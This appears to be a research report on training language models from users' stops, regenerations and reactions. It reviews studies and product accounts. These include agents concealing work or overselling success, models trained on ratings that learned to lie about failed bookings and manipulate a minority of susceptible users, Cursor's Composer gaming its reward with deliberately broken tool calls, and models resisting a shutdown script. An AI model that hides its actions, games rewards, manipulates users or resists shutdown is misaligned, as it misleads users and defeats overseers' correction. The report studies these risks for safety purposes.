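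Users don't seem to have stopped coding agents more often when the agents were writing less secure code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each commit. It found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, 0.15 where people and an agent wrote it together, and 0.12 where people wrote all of it themselves. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts in all three kinds of session, and interruption rates varied only between 3.5% and 5.2%. The tasks differed between the groups, and a single scanner rule produced a third of the findings, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Still, these results suggest that training on users' stops would do little to discourage such flaws.

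Concealment also occurs in these sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and overselling of success in 1.8%. The basic update can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, but even at these low rates it could strengthen concealment.

When a run goes badly, whether the user corrects the agent or gives up depends partly on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise in the task, rather than how long they had used the tool. Among troubled sessions of similar type and estimated value, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. The expertise rating drew partly on whether the user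 corrected the agent, so it isn't fully separate from how the session went. Even so, the same quality of work can produce different logs. An expert may interrupt, explain the problem and continue, while a novice may give up after the agent has finished its turn, which leaves no stop in the log.

### What a stop rate can and can't reveal

An example with invented rates shows how much the watching matters. Suppose 10% of an agent's turns are bad, and users stop 30% of the bad turns and 2% of the good ones. In 1,000 turns they stop 30 of the 100 bad turns and 18 of the 900 good ones, or 4.8% of all turns. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a stopped turn is bad is

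0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.03 / 0.048 = 62.5%

Now suppose the model is unchanged, but the same users watch more closely and stop 60% of the bad turns and 3% of the good ones.

| | Ordinary watching | Closer watching |
|---|---|---|
| All turns that users stop | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| Stopped turns that are bad | 62.5% | 69% |
| Bad turns that nobody stops | 70% | 40% |
| Unstopped turns that are bad | 7.4% | 4.4% |

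The two stop rates are close to what Anthropic found for new and experienced users. Attention could therefore explain the real difference, but this doesn't show that it does. A developer who compared two versions of a model by their stop rates could easily reject the better one because more attentive people had tested it.

The basic training update is less prone to this error. A penalty that depends on who is watching, and not on what the model did, adds noise that averages out over many runs. The penalty biases training when the model's behaviour affects how well people can watch.

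In this example, a stop is fairly strong evidence that the turn is bad, raising the probability from 10% to 62.5%. The absence of a stop is weak evidence that the turn is good, because it lowers the probability of a bad turn only from 10% to 7.4%. If the developer scores every unstopped turn as a success, 70 of the 100 bad turns earn the same reward as good work.

Training on such a signal can still improve the model. With +1 for an unstopped turn and −1 for a stop, a good turn scores 0.96 on average and a bad one 0.40. But a bad turn that users cannot recognize as bad scores 1, more than the average good turn, because users sometimes stop good turns.

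The stop rate alone can't tell a developer which situation they are in. If q is the share of bad turns, d the share of bad turns that users stop and f the share of good turns that they stop, then

stop rate = q · d + (1 − q) · f

The overall stop rate depends on the share of turns that are bad and on how often users stop bad and good turns, all of which are unknown. Different combinations can produce the same 4.8% rate. If 20% of turns are bad and users stop 20% of those and 1% of the rest, 83% of stopped turns are bad. If only 5% of turns are bad and users stop 20% of those and 4% of the rest, 21% of stopped turns are bad, and most penalties for stops fall on good turns.

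If stopping a good turn does as much harm as stopping a bad turn prevents, the user's ability to stop turns is worth having as long as more than half of all stops fall on bad turns. Ordinary watching meets this condition, since users stop 30 bad turns and 18 good ones. The condition fails in the case where only 21% of stopped turns are bad, and an agent with the off-switch game's payoffs would then prefer to bypass the user. With real software, these harms are rarely equal. A user who stops a good edit can usually ask for it again, while one who fails to stop a destructive command may lose data, so stops can be worth having even when fewer than half of them fall on bad turns.

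A falling stop rate is more informative when the developer also measures the quality of the work separately. Among Anthropic staff, human interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions alone could mean either that the model improved or that it learned to avoid being stopped. The rise in success makes improvement more likely, but Claude judged success from the session itself, so a transcript that misled the user could also have misled Claude.

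### Penalties that nobody chose

A developer may end up penalising stops without ever labelling them as bad. This could happen with the 0-to-100 session ratings that Baumann and colleagues offer for training reward models. They read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, which had ratings from 2 to 15. In one of the most common patterns, the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. In another, the agent's work had nothing to do with the request.

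This result is partly circular, since the rating instructions already treat an abrupt stop as a reason for a lower score. Some of these sessions were surely failures, but in others the user may have noticed a mistake in their own prompt after ten seconds and started again in a new window. A reward model fitted to the ratings would score both kinds among the worst transcripts in the collection. It might also give lower scores to whatever tends to come before an early stop, such as a plan presented for approval.

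People find the judgement hard too. When two of the researchers rated the same 90 sessions, their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although they ranked the sessions fairly similarly. Scores from a reward model trained on ratings like these would also be uncertain, but a single score wouldn't show that uncertainty.

### Regenerations and repeated requests in chat

There is less evidence about why people regenerate replies. Irvine and colleagues labelled regenerated replies as failures, assuming that the users were dissatisfied. This seems doubtful on a companion app, where someone enjoying a story may well want to see how else it could go. Their app asks users to rate 5% of replies with stars, and the dataset they released records both the ratings and the regenerations. Other researchers could check how often people regenerate a reply after giving it a high rating.

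Repeated requests in chat show the same ambiguity more clearly. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on training from user conversations, has a category for users who try again without saying what was wrong. In one of its two examples, a user who had asked for prompts to design a phone wallpaper repeats the request with the word "Best" added, which suggests disappointment. In the other, a user who has received ideas for summer-camp themes asks for "20 more", and later for 20 more again. Both users' messages get the same label, although the second user probably liked the ideas, or at least wanted a larger choice.

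Logs from a commercial design assistant suggest that rewording a request or leaving a chat often doesn't mean the assistant failed. In *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026), 44.4% of chat users reworded their requests, compared with 33.1% of people who searched a gallery of designs. The gallery users were mostly looking for better results, while the chat users mostly already had an output and wanted to change it, for instance to make it bluer. A developer who treated rewording as failure would conclude that the chat assistant was the worse product. The logs also showed 59.5% of chat users abandoning their work, but this figure was too high because it included some who had left the chat to export a finished design, which the software recorded under a different session.

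*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise describes the feedback in public chat logs as a noisy learning signal. Users can make the same click because they are dissatisfied, want variety or are curious about what the model would write next. None of these works counts how often each reason applies.

### Reactions to speed and presentation

Users sometimes leave a conversation because a reply was slow. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, used congestion at model providers as a natural experiment, since it delays some replies for reasons unrelated to their content. On compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models, each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. In about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from the WildChat collection, users were also less likely to continue after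 a delayed reply. Leaving a conversation is different from clicking stop, but if a developer trained on whether users continue, server speed would affect the training signal. Delays from congestion would only add noise, but a model controls how long it reasons, so users' impatience would add to the pressure towards shorter work.

People can be mistaken about their reasons for stopping, though asking them would still help. Compar:IA sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of streaming it word by word. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters also called them superficial or incorrect more often when they appeared all at once. A preference pair built from a regeneration could be distorted in the same way if the two answers were displayed differently.

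### What remains unmeasured

The only large count of users' reasons for stopping covers one coding product, and a model from the company that makes the product classified the reasons. There is no comparable count for the stop button in a chat window, where users may stop because they have read enough, the answer has gone wrong, or they have noticed a typo in their question. It is also unknown how much a model's behaviour affects how closely people watch it, which determines whether the model would benefit from hiding a plan.

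A developer could estimate the missing rates with two audits. One would ask a random sample of users why they had just stopped, and have an expert check the work. The other would have experts review a random sample of turns that nobody stopped. In the invented example, the first audit would find that 62.5% of stopped turns were bad and the second that 7.4% of unstopped turns were. Together with the stop rate of 4.8%, these give the share of all turns that are bad:

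0.048 × 0.625 + 0.952 × 0.074 ≈ 0.10

Users had stopped 30% of the bad turns, or 3% of all turns out of the 10% that were bad. If the developer repeated the audits after each round of training, they would see the share of bad turns fall if the model's work had improved. If the model had only learned to avoid stops, that share would stay the same and users would stop a smaller fraction of the bad turns.

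## Experiments that train language models on users' reactions

Logs can provide evidence of why people stop a model, but finding out what a model learns from their reactions requires training on them. Researchers have trained models on users leaving a chat, asking for another reply, complaining, and sending a heart or a thumbs-up. Leaving and asking for another reply are the most similar to a stop. In most of the experiments, the trained models gave replies that people preferred. In some, they also produced provocations, needless goodbyes and lies, because those drew better reactions too.

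### Predicting whether the user leaves or tries again

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used logs from Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot, which contain 3.1 million bot replies and as many user messages. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a reply would get a particular reaction, such as any answer, an answer of at least 20 words, or a joyful answer of at least 5 words. BlenderBot then drafted 20 replies to each message, and a classifier picked the one with the highest score, without any change to the chatbot's weights.

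Crowd workers compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's ordinary reply. In the table, "net wins" is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost. A language model labelled which replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| How the system chose a reply | Net wins | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
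|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's ordinary reply | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The draft BlenderBot gave the highest probability | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Most likely to get any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Most likely to get at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Most likely to get a joyful answer of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The "any answer" label is 0 if the user left after the reply and 1 otherwise, much as a developer might score a stopped run as zero. Choosing replies by this label did not improve them and made controversial replies more common. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies may provoke the user into responding one more time. That would be a form of stop avoidance, but the experiment did not test whether such replies kept users responding, because crowd workers judged single replies and no user continued the conversations.

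The differences in behaviour are also fairly uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per method. If so, the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is a difference of seven replies and could easily be chance. The rise in controversial replies is a difference of 15, which is somewhat better evidence of a real difference.

Irvine and colleagues tested their reward models on live users of a companion-chat app. For thirty days, separate groups of new users talked to the same chatbot. One group received its usual replies, while in the others a small reward model picked the best of several drafts. The researchers trained one reward model to predict whether the user would continue, another to predict whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and a third to predict both. The changes below are relative to the chatbot with no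 reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Regeneration rate | Users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting regenerations produced twice the gain in returning users that predicting departures did, which is the best evidence here that regenerations can be useful for training. This may be because a regeneration is a response to a particular reply, while the last reply in a conversation may just be where the user ran out of time. When users leave also depends on how quickly the chatbot replies. Irvine and colleagues found that delaying replies by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and delaying them by two seconds made conversations 6% shorter.

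The regeneration rate fell by about 8% in all three groups, although the gain in returning users ranged from 12% to 30%. A developer who compared the three versions by regeneration rate would have found almost no difference between them.

Training on the regeneration label also worked better with more data. In shorter tests, it lengthened conversations by 8.6% with 1.5 million training examples and by 20.6% with 12 million. The researchers warn against comparing tests from different periods, since the app and its users kept changing.

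Irvine and colleagues didn't examine how the content of the replies changed. People may have returned to a companion app because the stories were better or because the chatbot had become harder to leave, and a count of returning users includes both groups.

### Learning from what the user writes next

A developer can use the content of a user's follow-up message as well as the fact that the user replied. Earlier researchers sorted follow-up messages into praise and complaints, then trained models towards replies that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that this can make a model worse.

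Part of the problem is that users sometimes praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. The researchers examined two large collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS (which comes from a site where people compare models). The messages that led up to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and when the researchers read them, they found users thanking the model for such answers. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. Training on this praise would reward the model for complying.

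Sorting users' follow-up messages is also error-prone. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with the researchers' labels only 55% of the time when it labelled every follow-up in a conversation as praise, complaint or neither. At that error rate, many replies would enter training with the wrong label.

The researchers then tested whether the content of a complaint helps more than the fact that the user complained. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either from the original prompt alone or from the prompt and the complaint. For instance, if a user had asked for labels on a chart's y-axis, the second kind of rewrite could include them. Training on the complaint's content helped on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

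Part of the explanation is that the stronger model's fresh attempt was usually at least as good as the answer written in response to the complaint. On the LMSYS conversations, a reward model that could see the complaint preferred that answer only 48% of the time, and one that couldn't see the complaint did so 19% of the time. A complaint may also describe what one user wanted on one occasion, and someone else who sent the same prompt might have been happy with the original answer.

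Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting messages into praise and complaints. Their method uses the model's own ability to interpret the user's next message:

1. The model writes an answer, and the user responds.
2. The software shows the same model the original conversation again, adds the user's response as a "future user message", and tells the model to use it as guidance.
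3. The software calculates how probable each token of the original answer would have been with this extra information.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens that became more likely and lowers the probability of those that became less likely.

The score for token number i is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, and y_<i is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose a user asks for a more formal email. If this lowers the probability of "Hey" from 0.5 to 0.05, the token scores log 0.1, or about −2.3. The name of the recipient would be about as probable as before, so it would score close to zero. This addresses the credit-assignment problem from the beginning of the report, since one complaint doesn't lower the probability of the whole answer.

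The method depends on the model using the message as guidance. If the model instead inferred which answer was likely to have preceded such a complaint, it would assign the faulty answer a higher probability, and training would reinforce the fault.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, most chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When trained on randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but its score on the maths and coding prompts fell slightly.

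These gains came from the users' messages rather than from imitating the answers in the logs. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

The method also adapts quickly to individual users. In an experiment with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in over 95% of comparisons after 200 exchanges. When the simulated user's preference reversed, the model's answers soon changed to match. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method doesn't distinguish helpful from malicious guidance, so users could teach the model to break its safety rules or give evasive and misleading answers.

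If a user stopped the model and sent no further message, the stop would have no effect on this training. The researchers had to discard about 6,000 conversations with only one prompt and one answer because there was no later message to learn from. The README user did send another message, but a repeated request gives the model less information than "don't install anything" would.

The training also rewards unnoticed mistakes less than rewarding unstopped runs would. If a user changes the subject, the tokens of the previous answer score close to zero, with an occasional small positive score. In the earlier calculation, an unwanted installation that nobody noticed scored as high as good work. Here it would score roughly zero, unless the user thanked the agent for it.

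When the user does notice, the effect of training depends largely on which tokens it makes less likely. If an agent announces an installation and the user objects, training should lower the probability of the installation commands, but it might also lower the probability of the announcement that led to the objection. Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples come from ordinary chat, so they don't show how much the method would lower the probability of each in an agent run.

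### Rewarding hearts

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, which let them measure the effects on live users. They first checked whether their reward model could predict users' reactions to a new version of the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of heart reactions. The researchers hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so this check couldn't show what would happen once they did.

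The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which differed only in how heavily they weighted the reward for predicted hearts. At each step the model drafted four answers, and training made the one with the highest reward more likely. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
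| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in heart reactions started from a rate of only 0.1%, so it amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies. The estimate for the middle version is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

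Users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At a weight of 0.1, the model answered one greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. At 0.3, it learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation, and did so repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

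These goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in hearts. At a weight of 0.3, the model used "bye" in about 20,800 more replies per million. If each of those replies was 0.1 percentage points more likely to get a heart, as the training data suggest, the goodbyes would have added about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues observed may explain much more of the increase. It is also harder to classify as reward hacking, because some users may want a cheerful chatbot. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

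Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?". In Pang and colleagues' experiment, the classifier that predicted whether the user would answer raised the share of replies that asked for information from 32.5% to 47.5%. So the number of questions a model asks can rise or fall depending on which reaction the developer rewards, whether or not the questions are useful. A coding agent trained on stops may likewise ask more questions, because they prevent unwanted work, or fewer, because each one gives the user a moment to reconsider.

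Han and colleagues found that lowering the weight limited the problem. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repetitive goodbyes, although "bye" had already become almost three times as common. They noticed this pattern because they read the replies and the word is easy to count. A habit of leaving out bad news would be harder to find by reading replies and counting words.

### When the reaction is easier to change than the work

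The goodbyes were mostly harmless. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn seriously harmful behaviour if that behaviour earned better ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. Each round of training had four steps:

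1. The current model talks to simulated users, starting from situations that another model wrote in advance.
2. The simulated users rate its messages.
3. The software selects the conversations with the best and worst ratings.
4. Training makes the model's messages in the best conversations more likely and those in the worst conversations less likely.

The training method, KTO, resembles direct preference optimisation but needs only a good or bad label for each answer, instead of pairs of answers. This suits data from users, who normally see one answer at a time. Nobody showed the model examples of manipulation, so better-rated behaviour had to arise by chance.

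Williams and colleagues chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing | Support for the urge | To encourage it and even give advice on how to act on it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
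| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks so that the user is more likely to try it |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, though it sometimes behaved badly when users asked for advice, and it tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same effect appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

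The booking conversations are the closest to stop avoidance. The simulated user can't see the calls to the booking tool, so it only knows what the model tells it about the failure. Reporting the error tended to get the model a bad rating, while lying got it a good one, because the user wouldn't discover the missing booking until later. A coding agent that installs unwanted software in the background and reports only that it has updated the README also takes advantage of what the user can't see. RLIF's robot operators didn't have this problem because they watched the arm itself.

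### Targeting a few users

In the experiments above, every simulated user would reward the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the booking tool, since no user can see a failed call, but less so for the conversations about harmful urges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated those conversations with some users who rewarded the model for encouraging the urge and others who rewarded sound advice. The users' background descriptions contained hints about which kind they were.

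Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouragement, it learned to recognise those users and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions didn't have to call these users gullible for this to happen, because the model could learn to tell them apart by other differences.

A model can learn to encourage the urge only in users who reward it, even if they are a small minority. Suppose 98 of 100 users rate sound advice +1 and encouragement −1, while the other two do the reverse. A model that always gives sound advice scores 96 points in total, one that always encourages the urge scores −96, and one that distinguishes between the users scores 100. That is only 4 points more than always giving sound advice, but in every conversation with the minority, encouragement scores two points more than advice. Training can strengthen encouragement there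 without affecting the other conversations, as long as the model can tell them apart.

Something similar could happen with stops, although no experiment here tests it. A coding agent can see whether the user answers its questions within seconds, and it may be able to see whether the user has approved all actions in advance. If the agent escaped a penalty for hidden installations only when the user wasn't watching closely, it could learn to hide them from inattentive users and ask everyone else first. The average stop rate might barely change. Leike and colleagues' grid-world agents similarly learned to take the forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor was absent.

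### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to each round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the conversations about urges.

They also had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations as negative examples instead of removing them. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best.

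In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about success. The model instead learned to talk users out of the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This avoided the bad rating just as well and looked harmless enough to pass the filter.

As a filter, GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the openly harmful replies in the conversations about urges and politics, but it missed borderline cases, and the model being trained learned harmful behaviour from those. In the booking and advice conversations, it often failed to recognise the manipulation. A filter for hidden steps in coding sessions would probably have both problems, since agents also use background processes for good reasons.

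The manipulation was also hard to detect with standard tests. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and the trained models often scored no worse than the original. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the scores didn't differ. Adding safety training improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks might conclude that the problem was solved.

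Reading the model's reasoning helped only partly. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason privately before it answered, the text almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. The training had included no private reasoning, so the model learned to favour the behaviour without first writing down a plan to manipulate anyone. The researchers also note that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

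### How far the result applies to stops

The study shows that a language model can readily learn to manipulate users when manipulation gets better ratings, but not how often real people would rate manipulation higher. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they describe the feedback in the advice conversations as unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters if even a small fraction of real users would reward manipulation, which is a fairly modest assumption.

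Williams and colleagues cite some similar evidence from real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right.

The conversations also had only one or two messages from the model. Williams and colleagues tried conversations with up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The result may therefore not apply directly to a coding agent's much longer runs.

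None of these experiments penalised a model for being stopped, but researchers could adapt the booking conversations to do so. Simulated users would end the run whenever they saw an error or an unwanted step, and each stop would take a point off the model's score. The researchers would train one copy of the model with users who can see every tool call and another with users who can see only the model's messages. If both copies made fewer mistakes, the penalty would have improved the work. If only the second copy began to leave errors out of its messages, the likely cause would be that its users couldn't see the tool calls.

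### Shutdown resistance

Other researchers have tested whether language models resist being shut down. They tested finished models and did not measure the effects of a particular kind of training, so their results don't provide the missing evidence about training on stops.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews one of the largest of these tests, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

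When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting shutdown, o3 resisted 2% of the time and Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* raises objections to treating this as evidence of a general danger. The test used a single task in which resisting did no significant harm. After the instruction to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. In the original task, the models were also told to solve the problems and were given no reason to think that the shutdown mattered, so a model that got around the script may have been trying to finish the problems.

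A follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), also described in that review, supports this explanation. When they told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be erased and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased the resistance if the models had been trying to preserve themselves.

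The behaviour matters despite these objections, because users should be able to stop an agent without explaining why or convincing it that the stop takes priority over its task. But the tests don't show that penalising stops caused the resistance, because they don't compare models trained with and without such a penalty. Other kinds of training could have the same effect. A model rewarded only for finishing tasks could learn to avoid interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot did, even if the developer never trained it on users' stops.

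Shutdown tests also measure how a model behaves after it learns that a shutdown is coming, which is different from most forms of stop avoidance. The coding agent that hides its plan acts much earlier, so that the user never sees a reason to stop it. That agent could still halt immediately whenever someone clicked the stop button, and a shutdown test would then detect no resistance.

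## What developers report about products trained on user reactions

Cursor, OpenAI and the companion-chat company Chai have each described training a product on real users' reactions. Their accounts cover far more people than the experiments do, and some describe training that went wrong. But each company chose what to publish, and outsiders can check little of it. Chai trained on regenerations, but Cursor and OpenAI don't say that they use stops or regenerations in their rewards, so this section's claims about stops are mostly inference.

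### A suggestion that the user can ignore

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or ignores it. The model runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion is worth

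0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average. The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. With scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%. The reward that Cursor really uses also depends on the size of the suggestion, perhaps because a model could otherwise earn points by finishing words that the programmer had nearly typed.

The basic update needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users before it calculates the next step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model Cursor introduced with this method in 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same and the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. In that case, users would probably have ignored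 most of the suggestions the new model didn't make. That is a benefit, but the accept rate doesn't show whether the accepted code was correct.

Tab is a favourable case for learning from users because they see each suggested change before deciding whether to accept it, and the file stays the same until they do. A coding agent could edit a file without the user noticing.

Even so, a rejection can be ambiguous. The developers of RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, built their own version of the method. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes their editor plugin, which records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The plugin would record a rejection even if the user had looked away to answer the phone and hadn't read the suggestion.

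RLinf's developers also faced the baseline problem described earlier, because a live user reacts to only one suggestion per request. They used a method that doesn't need a group of attempts, though its updates are noisier. They had too few real users, so they used a language model to rate the suggestions instead. The trained model's average rating rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than that of a model about 20 times its size. These ratings don't show whether programmers would accept more suggestions.

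### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, mainly in simulated coding sessions, but a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model sometimes detects that an environment is fake and behaves differently there than in production. He gives no figures for how often this happens.

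Cursor added training on real user sessions. Software in the editor converts users' actions into reward signals, and each round of training uses billions of tokens from those sessions. Cursor then updates the model's weights, checks the new version on its test suites and releases it if it finds no significant decline. Jackson and colleagues say in their post on Composer that the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches of data.

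Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

The gains in the first two rows are small, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The two measures together are better evidence than complaints alone, because a user may delete bad code without complaining. But if the user never notices an error, it stays in the codebase and draws no complaint, just as correct code would. Most feedback arrives within an hour of the edit, so a bug discovered the following week would probably come too late to count against the run that caused it.

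### Broken calls on tasks the agent expected to fail

Cursor found two ways in which Composer had learned to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved invalid tool calls, such as a malformed instruction to read a file:

1. Cursor's pipeline discarded any example with an invalid tool call.
2. A failed attempt at a task could earn a negative reward, but a discarded example earned nothing.
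3. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer began to make invalid calls, which spared it the negative reward.

Training strengthened the broken calls even though it never used examples of them. An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that on hard tasks the model succeeds 20% of the time, fails 70% of the time and makes a broken call 10% of the time. Training gives success a push of +1, failure a push of −1 and a broken call no push. The average push is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. Because the three probabilities must add up to 1, an outcome becomes more likely when its push is above the average. The broken call's push of 0 is above −0.5, so broken calls become more likely. This can happen without the model planning it, although Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate.

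Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. In the invented case, a broken call then gets −1, which is below the new average of −0.6, so training makes it less likely.

Discarding stopped runs would create the same incentive, as the calculation on deleted runs showed. But the fix would not work as well for stops. Software can recognise an invalid tool call, and there is hardly ever a good reason to make one, whereas many stops aren't the agent's fault. Treating every stopped run as a negative example would remove the agent's incentive to provoke stops, but it would again give the agent a reason to hide whatever leads to them.

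### Questions in place of edits

The second behaviour was harder to recognise because it looked like good manners:

1. Cursor based part of the reward on the edits that Composer made.
2. A poor edit could lower the reward, while code that Composer never wrote could not.
3. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky.
4. The reward kept favouring questions, and the share of responses with edits fell.

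Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. A well-designed reward would stop favouring questions once an edit was likely enough to succeed. For example, if a good edit scored +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, editing would have the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a good edit was above 50%. Tab's reward has such a threshold, at 25% in the simplified version. Composer's reward had none, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the quirk or give details of the change.

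A reward based on stops could have the same flaw. When an agent asks a question, it ends its turn, so the user has nothing to interrupt. Suppose a finished turn scores +1 and a stopped one −1, and users stop 5% of turns with edits and 1% of turns that end in a question. Editing then scores 0.90 on average and asking scores 0.98. Even a perfect edit that no user stopped would score only +1, which is 0.02 more than the average for asking. Without a separate reward for completed work, training would give the agent little incentive to start that work.

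Some users would welcome a few more questions, while others would find them annoying. A stop rate doesn't separate useful questions from needless ones.

### Whether real users expose such behaviour

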